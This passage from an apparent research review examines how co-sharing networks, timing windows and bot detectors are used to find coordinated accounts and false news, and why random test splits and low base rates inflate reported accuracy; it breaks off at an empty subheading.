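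An account can belong to more than one of these groups. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 404 Twitter accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags on one day in October 2018. Their owners had let an app called Backfire Trump tweet for them about deaths from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but the owners may well have been sincere supporters of gun control.

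Coordination also affects how much evidence a co-sharing network contains, because the methods count each account separately. Suppose one person runs the accounts of users 4 and 5 in the six-user example. Article F then has one sharer in common with each of B, C and D. Its tally drops from 3–1 against it to 2–1, and all of the remaining evidence comes from one person.

### The same link within seconds

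Many pages share the same popular story, but they rarely do so within seconds of each other, again and again. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, used this idea to look for coordination on Facebook before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election. They studied public pages, groups and verified profiles, not private accounts, and let the data set the time limit:

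1. For each link, they measured the time between its first and second share, and selected the 10% of links with the shortest gaps.
2. They measured how long each of these links took to reach half of its total shares. The median of these times became the threshold.
3. They looked for pages and groups that had shared the same link within that threshold, and kept those that did so repeatedly (more than four times in the 2018 data and more than three times in the 2019 data).

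If the quickest links typically took 30 seconds to reach half their shares, the threshold would be 30 seconds. In *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread*, a study of Covid-19 misinformation on Facebook, software of this type calculated a threshold of 71 seconds.

The 2018 data contained 107,842 shares by 6,217 pages, groups and profiles. The method found 82 of these sharers to be coordinated, in 24 networks. In the 2019 data, it found 606 of 8,148 sharers to be coordinated, in 92 networks. Of the 116 networks, 73 had only two members, and some of those may be two pages with the same owner.

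Every dataset has a quickest 10% of links, so the first two steps produce a threshold even if nobody is coordinating. The third step therefore has to exclude most of the coincidences, but it can't exclude people who follow the same news closely. The Covid-19 study found 1,390 linked pages and groups, which it interpreted as holding similar views and paying close attention to each other, not necessarily as having been organised by anyone.

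Giglietto and colleagues checked profile and cover pictures for signs of deception. In 2018, 27% of the coordinated networks consisted entirely of pages and groups that shared political news while presenting themselves as non-political, for example as entertainment. Networks with more openly political members shared a wider range of outlets. Some of the other networks promoted a single site, which the researchers attribute mainly to commercial motives.

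### What a tighter time window gains and loses

An invented example shows how much flagging depends on the time window. Two unrelated accounts share the same 20 articles, each account posting each article at a random moment in the 24 hours after it appears. If the window is w hours, the chance that they share a given article within w hours of each other is 2w/24 − (w/24)². A rule flags every pair of accounts that does this for at least three of the 20 articles.

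Suppose there are 100,000 such unrelated pairs, plus three coordinated pairs whose posts are always 5 seconds, 5 minutes and 40 minutes apart:

| Window | Unrelated pairs flagged, on average | Coordinated pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.001 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 minute | 0.3 | 1 of 3 |
| 10 minutes | about 250 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 hour | about 22,000 | 3 of 3 |

The one-minute window flags almost no unrelated pairs, but it misses the two slower pairs. The one-hour window finds all three but also flags 22,000 unrelated pairs. If the rule required five matches instead of three, the ten-minute window would flag fewer than one unrelated pair on average and still find the pair that posts five minutes apart. However, a new group would go undetected until it had made five matches.

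Real shares also bunch together more than this. If everyone shared each article within two hours of its publication, the one-minute window would flag about 420 unrelated pairs instead of fewer than one. A window short enough for slow news can therefore flag many unrelated pairs when a story breaks.

A tight time window would miss some real campaigns because their accounts share the same links too slowly. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared how quickly accounts in several state-backed campaigns shared the same links. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns labelled 2019 showed little or no coordination at short timescales. Later campaigns from both countries showed almost as much as the Russian campaign labelled 2018.

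Timing is also easy for an organiser to change. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) criticises earlier methods for this and instead looks for departures from regular statistical patterns in how fast and how often pages share. The researchers tested the approach on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 popular English-language pages that had mentioned leading US politicians. Broniatowski's *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook* (2021) had already tried to define "simultaneous" sharing on a firmer statistical basis.

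### Similar sharing histories

Pacheco and colleagues' method can work without timing. In one case study, they compared the full retweet histories of 11,669 Twitter accounts that had posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. They excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because short histories can match by chance.

They gave each retweeted post a weight that falls as the post becomes more popular, using a formula called TF-IDF:

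weight = times the account retweeted the post × log(all accounts / accounts that retweeted it)

They then measured the similarity of two accounts as the cosine between their lists of weights, which is 0 if the accounts retweeted nothing in common and 1 if the lists are proportional.

Suppose there are 10,000 accounts, and two of them have each retweeted five popular posts and five obscure ones, once each. Each popular post has 5,000 retweeters and each obscure one has 10. With base-2 logarithms, a popular post has a weight of 1 and an obscure one has a weight of about 10. If the two accounts have only the five popular posts in common, their similarity is 5 × 1² / (5 × 1² + 5 × 10²), or about 0.01. If they have only the five obscure posts in common, it is about 0.99.

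Finally, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of links and treated each connected group as possibly coordinated. Two groups stood out, one retweeting messages in favour of the White Helmets and the other messages against them. The method's precision was high when the researchers checked accounts by hand, but they regarded any accounts with many retweets in common as suspicious in this context. The check therefore doesn't show whether the groups were organised or just devoted to their cause.

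Keeping a fixed percentage of links has the same weakness as the "quickest 10%" rule, since some links are always the strongest. For future work, Pacheco and colleagues suggest comparing the links with those in randomly shuffled data, much as Keßler and colleagues did with news domains.

In *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media*, Ng and Iamnitchi (2023) link accounts that used the same hashtags, though the method also works with web addresses. For each hashtag, they take the smaller of the two accounts' counts, so an account that used it ten times and another that used it twice get a link of weight 2. Multiplying the counts, as some article graphs do, would give 20. They then filter out links that could be due to chance in two steps. They drop every pair with a total weight of 1, then estimate the weight that the two accounts' general activity would produce by chance and keep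 only links that exceed it at a significance level of about 1%.

In a large network, many coincidental links remain after filtering, so Ng and Iamnitchi treat the remaining links as a starting point. Within each cluster, they search for pairs of accounts with unusual timing, wording and network position, without setting a fixed time limit. They recommend that people examine those accounts.

### Who shares false news

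Estimates of how much false news comes from bots differ widely, partly because researchers studied different populations. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) collected all 13.6 million tweets that linked to 120 unreliable sites between May 2016 and March 2017. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) and *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied accounts matched to registered US voters. All three papers labelled stories by their source rather than individually.

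| | Accounts studied | Concentration of sharing | Signs of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Random sample of 915 accounts that had linked to the sites, and 961 of the most active | 6% of the random sample, all labelled bots, accounted for 31% of the tweets | 33% of the most active accounts labelled bots |
| Grinberg and colleagues | 16,442 voters, August to December 2016 | 0.1% made 79.8% of fake-news shares | Many heavy sharers thought to be partly automated |
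| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | 664,391 voters, August to November 2020 | 0.3% made 80% of fake-news shares | At most about 7.1% of heavy sharers were bots |

Shao and colleagues found that likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. Other users retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted people. However, 6% of 915 is only about 55 accounts, and how much 55 heavy posters tweet can vary a lot between samples. The accounts that most influenced the spread were also unlikely to be bots.

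The two voter studies started from accounts that seemed to belong to real people, so they show how much a few real people can share but can't settle how common bots are on the whole platform. In the 2016 data, the heavy sharers were 0.1% of the panel, or about 16 people. Half of them tweeted at least 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of the heavy sharers probably used software to post some of their tweets.

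Baribi-Bartov and colleagues examined 2,107 heavy sharers of fake news and found little support for that explanation. The 7.1% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points and did not differ significantly from the figure for heavy sharers of other political news. The heavy sharers of fake news posted at the same times of day as other people and were no more likely to use apps that support automation. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, and the researchers concluded that most of the volume probably came from people repeatedly retweeting by hand. The average age of these sharers was 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

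Removing bots would therefore leave most of these prolific sharers in an article graph. On average, each posted 15.9 links to political news a day, 2.8 of them to fake-news sites. If every link led to a different article, one such sharer would add almost 1.9 million connections to the graph in four months. More than half a million of these would be between an article from a fake-news site and one from another outlet.

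Automated news feeds may do less harm. Samory and colleagues checked their Twitter data against a list of more than 300 known news bots and found that these had written less than 0.1% of the tweets. Almost every busy bot posted stories from just one credible outlet. Such a bot links that outlet's articles to each other, but it adds nothing to an outlet graph, which links two outlets only when the same account has shared both.

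### How reliably detectors recognise bots

Shao and colleagues used Botometer, a program that rates how bot-like an account is from 0 to 1 by comparing more than a thousand of the account's features with those of known bots and people. They counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots. Botometer had an AUC of 0.94 in tests on labelled accounts, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites 0.99 for a later version.

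Even when a bot detector has a high AUC, most of the accounts it flags can be human. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector flags 80% of the bots and 5% of the people. It flags 160 bots and 490 people, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts are human. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 6.5% of the accounts were bots, more than three times the true share.

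In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts they already knew to be bots or people. They followed the scores for three months and found that they gave imprecise estimates of the number of bots, especially in a language other than English.

Grinberg and colleagues explain in a supplement that they used an automatic filter to remove bots from the panel, and it flagged 141 accounts. They checked some of these by hand and restored 15 after confirming that the matched voter controlled the account. Because they didn't check the rest, the filter may have wrongly flagged more than 15.

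Shao and colleagues got similar results with several cut-offs, and they found that accounts did not get higher scores just for being busy. These checks support their comparison between heavy and ordinary sharers more than they support the exact percentages. Other researchers disagree about how much bots matter. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* notes that some studies found many bots but only a limited effect on the conversation.

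Bot detection is also a poor substitute for detecting coordination. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored like people. Suspected bots can also lack signs of coordination. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* looked at accounts that blamed arson for the fires. Earlier work had suspected that many of these accounts were bots, but with a one-minute window they did not form the tight clusters one would expect if software were making them all retweet the same posts. Tight clusters aren't proof of automation either, because a very popular post can produce them.

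### Accounts run by AI

An operator can use a language model to write in a different style for each account, which weakens any detector that looks for identical wording. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020 and matched sequences of hashtags instead of sentences, reasoning that a campaign's paraphrased messages would still need the same hashtags to reach the same people. The same applies to links, since accounts that promote an article have to share it however they word their posts. Co-sharing records can therefore remain somewhat useful when the text no longer reveals an operator. But AI can also help operators imitate the varied histories and irregular hours of real users.

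There is little direct evidence yet on how AI-run accounts change co-sharing networks, and some of the evidence cited is older than it appears. *AI-driven disinformation*, a 2025 policy paper, cites a 2024 study for the finding that about 33% of the top sharers of dubious sites were probably automated. Shao and colleagues had reported the same percentage in 2018, using tweets that predate today's language models.

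### Coordination and accuracy

Coordination between accounts is at most indirect evidence that the articles they share are false, and only if coordinated groups in that place and period promote false stories more than other people do.

Giglietto and colleagues' results show how unstable that connection is. They compared the links with a list of 332 Italian sites that fact-checkers had identified as problematic:

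| Share of links leading to listed sites | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated shares | 39% | 4.87% |
| Other shares | 5% | 4.53% |

In 2018, the odds that a link led to a listed site were 12 times as high for coordinated shares as for others, though 61% of coordinated shares led to sites that were not on the list. A year later the odds were only 1.08 times as high, so coordination was almost no help in identifying listed sites. Facebook's new policies or changes in the networks' strategy may explain the drop. New sites may also have replaced the listed ones, in which case the 2019 figure understates the connection. Coordinated pages were still much more likely than others to appear on a separate list of pages known for problematic content (6.8% against 0.3%).

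Health authorities can also benefit from coordinated sharing. *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities on facebook* found that pro-vaccine networks in Britain and the United States amplified public health bodies such as the NHS and the CDC. A detector that treated coordination as a sign of falsehood would have rated accurate medical advice as less credible because these networks shared it.

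A group that promotes unreliable sites may also share accurate news. Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts*, followed a coordinated Facebook network that later began posting links to the respected newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. A model that had learned to count shares by the network's pages against an article would have rated these newspapers' articles lower.

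Whether coordination is dishonest is a separate question. Facebook's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" targets groups that deceive people about their identity or activities, even if their posts are true. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, argue that the timing of shared links does not make clear when coordination becomes inauthentic. They also find that the company, now Meta, has narrowed its definition, so some activity that once broke the rules can stay on the platform.

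### Whether promoters can fake an audience

Samory and colleagues claim that an outlet can't easily fake its position in a co-sharing network. This holds against a single busy account because they count each user only once per pair of outlets. A bot that posts the same two links 1,000 times has no more effect than a person who posts each link once.

Other research has found that manipulated engagement can mislead false-news detectors. Both findings can be true, because a few accounts that make up a tiny share of a large outlet's audience can dominate the audience of a new article. Editors are also least likely to have a fact-check for new articles, so the network's estimate would be most useful for the articles where it is easiest to distort.

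## Testing on later news, where falsehoods are rare

An article is hardest to judge when it is new, but most of the tests described so far gave the models information that nobody would have at that point. Researchers usually shuffled the articles, trained the models on a random selection and tested them on the rest, so a model could classify an article from January using verdicts and shares from June.

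A test that resembles real use follows four rules:

1. Train on earlier news and test on later news.
2. Calculate user representations and links only from shares and verdicts that existed at the time.
3. When judging an article, count only the shares made before the moment of judgement.
4. Include outlets that the model did not see in training, and report their results separately.

The six-user example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose article F appears on day 10. User 4 shares it that day, user 5 on day 12 and user 6 on day 13. User 5 doesn't share B until day 14, and fact-checkers don't publish their verdict on D until day 15. All the other shares and verdicts are older.

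| At the end of | F's sharers in common with false articles | F's sharers in common with true articles |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 1 (C) | 0 |
| Day 12 | 2 (C) | 0 |
| Day 15 | 3 (C and D) | 1 (B) |

The finished incidence matrix contains only the last row. A test based on it measures how well the method works on day 15, which may be too late to be useful.

Karnam, Kundu and colleagues came close to following the rules in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (2026), where they trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. In one collection, from Reddit, the training posts end in March 2019 and the test posts start in June. They built their user graph only from people in the training posts, so users who first appear later have no representation of their own.

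*Revisiting Fake News Detection* uses separate article graphs for training, tuning and testing, each containing only shares made by the end of its period. The procedure still has two weaknesses. It sorts articles by publication date, so it treats even an article published on the last day of training as already judged by fact-checkers. It also counts every share up to the end of the test period, which gives the first test articles much longer to collect sharers than the last ones.

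### When later shares are a leak

A model may use shares from the test period if they had already happened when it made its estimate. The harmonic algorithm, for instance, depends on such shares, and a platform that reruns it every few hours can use all the shares up to each run. But if an article from 1 November is judged in a test partly by what its sharers did on 25 November, the score will overstate how well the system would have worked on 1 November.

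The same calculation is fine for labelling an archive, since all the shares already exist. CSI's original results fit that use better than breaking news, because its user graph included the test articles. Wu and Hooi's test of DECOR falls in between, because they ordered the articles by time but calculated the links from the complete record of reposts.

### How far scores fall

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared random and time-ordered splits for text classifiers. On Twitter 15, a collection of 1,490 tweets, the language model BERT had an F1 of 0.879 with a random split and 0.529 when it was trained on older tweets and tested on the newest ones. Near-identical tweets explain part of the difference. In one random split, 35 of the 149 test tweets were almost identical to a training tweet, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. The time-ordered test set had only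 three such tweets.

Data on who shared what can leak in a similar way. If a hoax circulates under two web addresses, the same people may share both, and a random split can put one address in the training set and the other in the test set.

The researchers also found that the rumours and non-rumours in the Weibo collection, which Ruchansky and colleagues used for CSI, come from periods that don't overlap, so they had to sort each class by date separately. Even then, a model could do well by recognising when a post was written.

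Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, repeated the comparison with models that also use comments or user profiles. They tried both directions, training on older posts to judge newer ones and the reverse:

| Accuracy | Random split | Older to newer | Newer to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15, comment network | 0.838 | 0.415 | 0.498 |
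| Twitter 16, comment network | 0.854 | 0.489 | 0.517 |
| Weibo (the CSI collection), text and comments | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.792 |
| Weibo (a 2020 collection), text and comments | 0.959 | 0.850 | 0.940 |

The Twitter tasks have four categories, so random guesses were right only about a quarter of the time. On the CSI collection, accuracy fell by less than one point in the usual direction but by 16 points in the other. The small drop is not very reassuring, because the collection's two classes come from separate periods.

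None of these models links articles through common sharers. The best comparison for models that use sharing networks is in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, which tested GCNFN, UPFD, FANG and DECOR on FakeNewsNet. The largest fall in F1 was 8.6 points. DECOR scored 0.847 on political news and 0.857 on celebrity news, compared with 0.948 and 0.903 in Wu and Hooi's own test. Some of that difference may be because the two studies used different versions of FakeNewsNet.

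*From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a study of models that predict how posts spread, found that random splits inflated scores much more on some datasets than on others, so it would be hard to correct an old result by subtracting a standard amount. Splitting by post also left some of the same users in both training and test data.

### A test on 5.5 million articles

All these collections are small, and in most of them between a quarter and a half of the items are false. *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter* describes a test closer to an ordinary stream of news. It dates from 2017, and both Twitter and the available models have changed a lot since, but few later studies have a similar design.

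From August to December 2017, the researchers collected tweets with links to mainstream outlets, news agencies, scientific publishers, fact-checkers and hundreds of sites with poor reputations. They added everything shared by about 160 selected users, many of them very active, and ran further searches to fill gaps. The final dataset had 88 million tweets by 9 million users, linking to 5.5 million articles.

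The source-level labels came from two lists of low-quality sites. One had 581 sites from OpenSources, which Samory and colleagues also used, and the other had 500 from the company Metacert; 331 sites were on both. Each test used one of the lists, counting every article from a listed site as a hoax and every other article as a non-hoax.

The researchers trained the logistic regression on articles that first appeared between 1 September and 20 October, using only tweets about them from before 30 October. They tested it on articles that first appeared between 31 October and 26 November. To reduce computation, they kept only alternate days, which left 787,601 articles for training and 607,299 for testing.

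The simplest model gave each user one weight, as Tacchini and colleagues had done with Facebook likes, and ignored the text. With the OpenSources labels, it flagged 57.6% of the articles from listed sites and 2.6% of the others. Those look like respectable figures, yet only a third of the flagged articles came from listed sites:

| | From listed sites | From other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the test | 13,388 | 593,911 |
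| Proportion flagged | 57.64% | 2.60% |
| Articles flagged | about 7,717 | about 15,442 |

Precision is 7,717 / (7,717 + 15,442), or 33.3%. There were 44 times as many articles from other sites, so a small error rate among them produced twice as many incorrect flags as correct ones. Accuracy was about 96.5%, lower than the 97.8% that flagging nothing would have scored.

### Precision and the base rate

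The same calculation works for any detector. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the proportion of true articles wrongly flagged, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

CSI's accuracy on Twitter was 89.2%, in a collection where half the articles were false. Suppose a model were right about 89.2% of each class in the 2017 test. It would flag about 11,900 articles from listed sites and 64,100 others, for a precision of about 16%. Here is the precision of both models at four base rates:

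| Base rate | User-only logistic regression | 89.2% accurate on each class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 89% |
| 10% | 71% | 48% |
| 2.2% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4% |

Either model would look ready to use if tested on a balanced collection. At the 2.2% base rate, the logistic regression would have to cut its false alarms from 2.6% of other articles to 0.14% to reach 90% precision with the same recall.

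The harmonic algorithm came very close to the hypothetical model. In one setting, it correctly classified 91.2% of listed-site articles and 89.7% of the others, with a precision of 16.6%. The researchers ran it on a larger set of about 2.5 million later articles, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the logistic regression.

The 2.2% figure isn't an estimate of how common false news was on Twitter, because the researchers deliberately collected links to low-quality sites and to mainstream ones, and source-level labels are only a rough guide to which articles are false. Anyone planning to use a detector would need to estimate the share of false news in their own stream, preferably by having people check a random sample.

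### Articles with more shares

The researchers also reported the user-only model's results for articles that had reached various numbers of shares:

| Shares of the article | Listed-site articles found | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 57.6% | 2.6% | 33.3% |
| At least 2 | 72.1% | 4.4% | 41.4% |
| At least 5 | 82.6% | 4.5% | 50.2% |
| At least 10 | 87.1% | 4.4% | 54.3% |

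Recall improves a great deal for articles with at least ten shares. Precision also rises, but only because listed sites supplied a larger share of these articles. False alarms became more common. The published figures imply that about 5.6% of these articles came from listed sites. If that share had stayed at 2.2%, precision would have been about 31%, slightly lower than for all articles.

So the model became more likely to flag articles of both kinds as more users shared them. A higher threshold for flagging popular articles could have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lost some of the extra recall.

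### Which outlets get flagged

In early trials, people reacted badly when the system flagged obviously reliable stories from well-known newspapers. These papers also publish so much that a low error rate produces a steady supply of embarrassing mistakes. The researchers therefore looked at how often each method flagged individual outlets:

| Articles flagged | Logistic regression, all training articles | Logistic regression, training articles with 2+ shares | Harmonic, equal sampling | Harmonic, 4-to-1 sampling |
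|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| *The Washington Post* | 3.1% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Reuters | 1.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Fox News | 3.1% | 1.4% | 40.4% | 8.1% |
| Breitbart | 11.0% | 6.3% | 78.0% | 20.8% |
| Daily Caller | 50.6% | 39.6% | 86.4% | 29.1% |
| Conservative Daily Post | 84.5% | 79.4% | 98.2% | 92.7% |

The two harmonic columns differ only in how many articles the researchers labelled as reliable. The algorithm has no setting to compensate for an uneven mix of labels, so they took a random sample of unlisted articles, either as many as there were listed ones or four times as many. Changing the sample size alone moved Fox News's flag rate from 40% to 8%. A flag rate from this method is therefore weak evidence about an outlet by itself, though the ranking of outlets is more stable.

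Politics may also influence the ranking, since Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Caller all have conservative audiences. Labels for whole sites can't show how large that influence is.

For practical use, the researchers preferred to train the logistic regression only on articles with at least two shares. This lowered recall from 57.6% to 46.8%, but the model would flag only 19 of every 10,000 *New York Times* articles instead of 83. When they added the words in each article's title and description, the model found 84.8% of listed-site articles with at least ten shares, with a precision of 65.4%.

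### Finding sites on the other list

The researchers also used the two lists to test whether the model had learned more than who follows the listed sites. They trained it on one list, then looked at articles from sites that appeared only on the other.

Trained on OpenSources, the user-only model flagged 42.6% of the articles from sites that only Metacert listed. Trained on Metacert, it flagged 18.3% of the articles from sites that only OpenSources listed. The 42.6% is impressive because this test is harder than an ordinary one with unseen outlets. Earlier articles from the same sites had counted as non-hoaxes during training.

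The researchers also counted a whole site as suspicious if the model flagged more than 5% of its articles. This rule caught 75% of the Metacert-only sites with at least 20 articles, and 77% of the OpenSources-only sites when the model was trained on Metacert. These results are less impressive than they seem, because the user-only model flagged 3.8% of all test articles, so a site could pass 5% with a share of flagged articles only slightly above average. The researchers chose the 5% threshold after looking at the results for individual outlets, and they didn't report how many sites on neither list exceeded it.

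They argue that many apparent errors aren't errors, because neither list is complete. They found some of the most heavily flagged sites only while looking for false alarms. This is a fair point. If half of the 15,442 "wrong" flags had pointed to unreliable articles, precision would have been 67% instead of 33%. But incomplete lists also hide falsehoods that the model missed, and some of the 7,717 "correct" flags must have been on accurate articles from listed sites. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen flags by hand would have given a much better estimate of precision.

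The researchers say their system measures reputation and captures too little of the text's meaning to tell genuine news from fake. They suggest using it to help moderators and fact-checkers find sites worth inspecting. A precision of 33% is quite good for that purpose. If a checker opened flagged articles at random, about one in three would come from a listed site, compared with one in 45 without the model. That precision would be too low for a system that automatically hid or labelled articles.

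### Waiting for shares or acting early

The researchers counted shares at the end of the collection period, so an article in the group with at least ten shares could have had 1,000. Its later sharers may have supplied most of the evidence, so the results for that group don't show that ten sharers are enough to judge an article. To measure early detection, a test has to use only an article's first share, then its first ten, then its first 100, for example, and report the result at each point.

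Waiting for a number of shares does less harm than it may seem. When a story that will eventually be shared 1,000 times reaches its tenth share, 99% of its spread is still to come. A story that ends with 12 shares has nearly stopped spreading by then, but it also does less damage. The main drawback is that many articles would never reach the threshold, since 65% of those in the training data had only one share. The text is probably the better guide for these, as Della Vedova and colleagues found with Facebook posts with few likes.

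The earliest shares may also carry more information than later ones. *Revisiting Fake News Detection* counts a share as early if it came within 30 minutes of publication for political news, or within five minutes for celebrity news. People who shared early were more likely to have shared only true or only false articles. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that people with strong opinions react faster to news that suits them.

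The DAWN model uses this pattern to adjust the article graph. It sorts the shares behind each link into four groups by whether the share was early and whether that user usually shares early. A small neural network then learns from labelled articles to weaken the links that tend to join true articles to false ones. In the time-ordered test, DAWN's F1 was 0.898 on political news and 0.930 on celebrity news, about 5 and 7 points above DECOR's.

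DAWN still used all the shares up to the end of the test period, so these scores don't measure early detection either. Automated feeds could also explain the pattern. An account that posts celebrity stories within five minutes of publication could be a feed for one site, which would make its history one-sided even if its owner had no strong opinions. Giving early shares extra weight would also make a system easier for organisers to manipulate.

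### Getting the data today

Retrieving the 88 million posts needed to repeat the 2017 test would now cost $440,000, because X (formerly Twitter) charges developers $0.005 per post. X also limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, so the collection would take more than 29 months. Anyone who needs it sooner has to negotiate an Enterprise plan. The pay-per-use system replaced two flat-rate plans in April 2026 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

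Researchers can apply to use Meta's Content Library. According to Meta's *Data dictionary*, the library's Facebook data covers posts to Pages, groups and events, and posts by profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers. It leaves out posts that smaller, unverified accounts make on their own profiles, so a co-sharing network built from it would lack many ordinary sharers. Applicants must belong to an academic or other qualified research institution, and CASD, a French secure-data centre, now reviews applications for Meta.

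Working with the data is also restricted. The Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ objects in *Threads*, part of its assessment of platforms' transparency, that the library's programming interface doesn't let researchers download structured data to their own machines. Meta's secure environment is free, but an alternative run by the data archive SOMAR has charged fees since January 2026.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger claim to data. Article 40 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide it. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes this arrangement as helpful but imperfect. The Act covers Facebook and X, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

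Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act covers publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, including €40 million for failures under this provision. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, and will stop contractually forbidding them from scraping public posts. It has until January 2027 to make the changes. The EU's Board for Digital Services considered the plan insufficient.

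A second route lets researchers apply for vetted status and request data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment.

Access to platform data doesn't guarantee a complete record. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe how they recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts around two elections, then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research tools. Meta's follower threshold alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content.

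Missing posts could distort a test of co-sharing. If platforms remove false stories more often than true ones, a collection made afterwards will contain too low a proportion of false stories and lack the links those stories would have created between their sharers. The false stories that remain may also be the harder ones to recognise. Researchers can avoid much of this by collecting shares as they happen, as in the 2017 study, but only if a platform lets them retrieve posts quickly and in large numbers. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining what that means.

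## Measuring what the network adds and where it fails with unknown users

Even a fair test on later news measures only a model's overall accuracy. If a model uses the article's text, the sharers' profiles and the links between sharers, nearly all its accuracy may come from the text. To find out what the links contribute, researchers can deliberately corrupt them and run the model again.

### Three checks

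- Remove the links: train the same model on the same users and articles, but with nothing connecting them. Any drop in accuracy is what the links were adding.
- Shuffle the links: keep the same number, but reconnect them at random. If accuracy holds up, the model didn't need to know who shared what.
- Sort the test items by how many of their users appear in the training data, and score each group separately. A user who doesn't appear there is an unknown user.

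Swapping links between pairs of users changes who shared what, but not how many articles each user shared or how many users shared each article. In the six-user example, user 4 shared the false article D and user 1 shared the true article A. If they swap, so that user 4 has A and user 1 has D, F's tally goes from 3–1 against it to 2–2. A model that does equally well after many such swaps isn't using co-sharing. A cruder shuffle would also change how popular each article is. Popularity alone can help a model, as Wu and Hooi found with DECOR, so a drop in performance would mix the two effects.

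*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) defines further variants for graph datasets in general. One links every node to every other. Another keeps the real links but replaces each node's description with a unique identifier, which shows how well a model can perform using the links without text or profiles.

For the third check, suppose A to D are the training articles. E's only sharer is known, and so are two of F's three sharers. An article shared only by user 6 would have no known users, so a model could use only its text.

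### Repost trees with the links removed

Karn and Jensen removed and shuffled links in the UPFD collections, which hold 314 repost trees from PolitiFact and 5,464 from GossipCop. They trained five graph models, which differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' numbers. For comparison, they trained a plain neural network that ignores links and averages the numbers of all the nodes in a tree. These are the accuracies in their results table, with 95% confidence intervals:

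| | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GNN-CL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
| No links | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

On GossipCop, four of the five graph models are within one point of the network without links. On PolitiFact, the intervals are too wide to rank the models. Each round of testing used about 31 articles, so a single article changes the score by about three points.

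The paper's text gives different figures from its table for the network without links, 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact. The best graph model leads by about two points on each collection using the text's figures, which fits the paper's conclusion that the gaps are often within 1–2%. Its lead grows to 5.3 and 8.4 points using the table's figures, and the two intervals on GossipCop don't overlap.

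Even if the larger gap is right, the links may not explain it. GCNFN receives the article's text a second time, after it has combined the nodes. The network without links receives that text only as part of an average over the whole tree, and GossipCop trees have a mean of 58 nodes. A fairer comparison would give that network the text separately too. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* avoids this problem when it tests its own model with and without links, because it removes the extra copy of the text from both versions. In that test, the links added at most four points.

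The links add so little because the trees are flat. Karn and Jensen found that 77% of the sharers in the average GossipCop tree are attached directly to the article, and 61% in the average PolitiFact tree. If every sharer were attached directly, one round of message passing would give the article the average of its sharers' numbers, which is almost exactly what the network without links computes. Some of this flatness may come from the rules for guessing who reposted from whom.

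### Shuffled links and shuffled features

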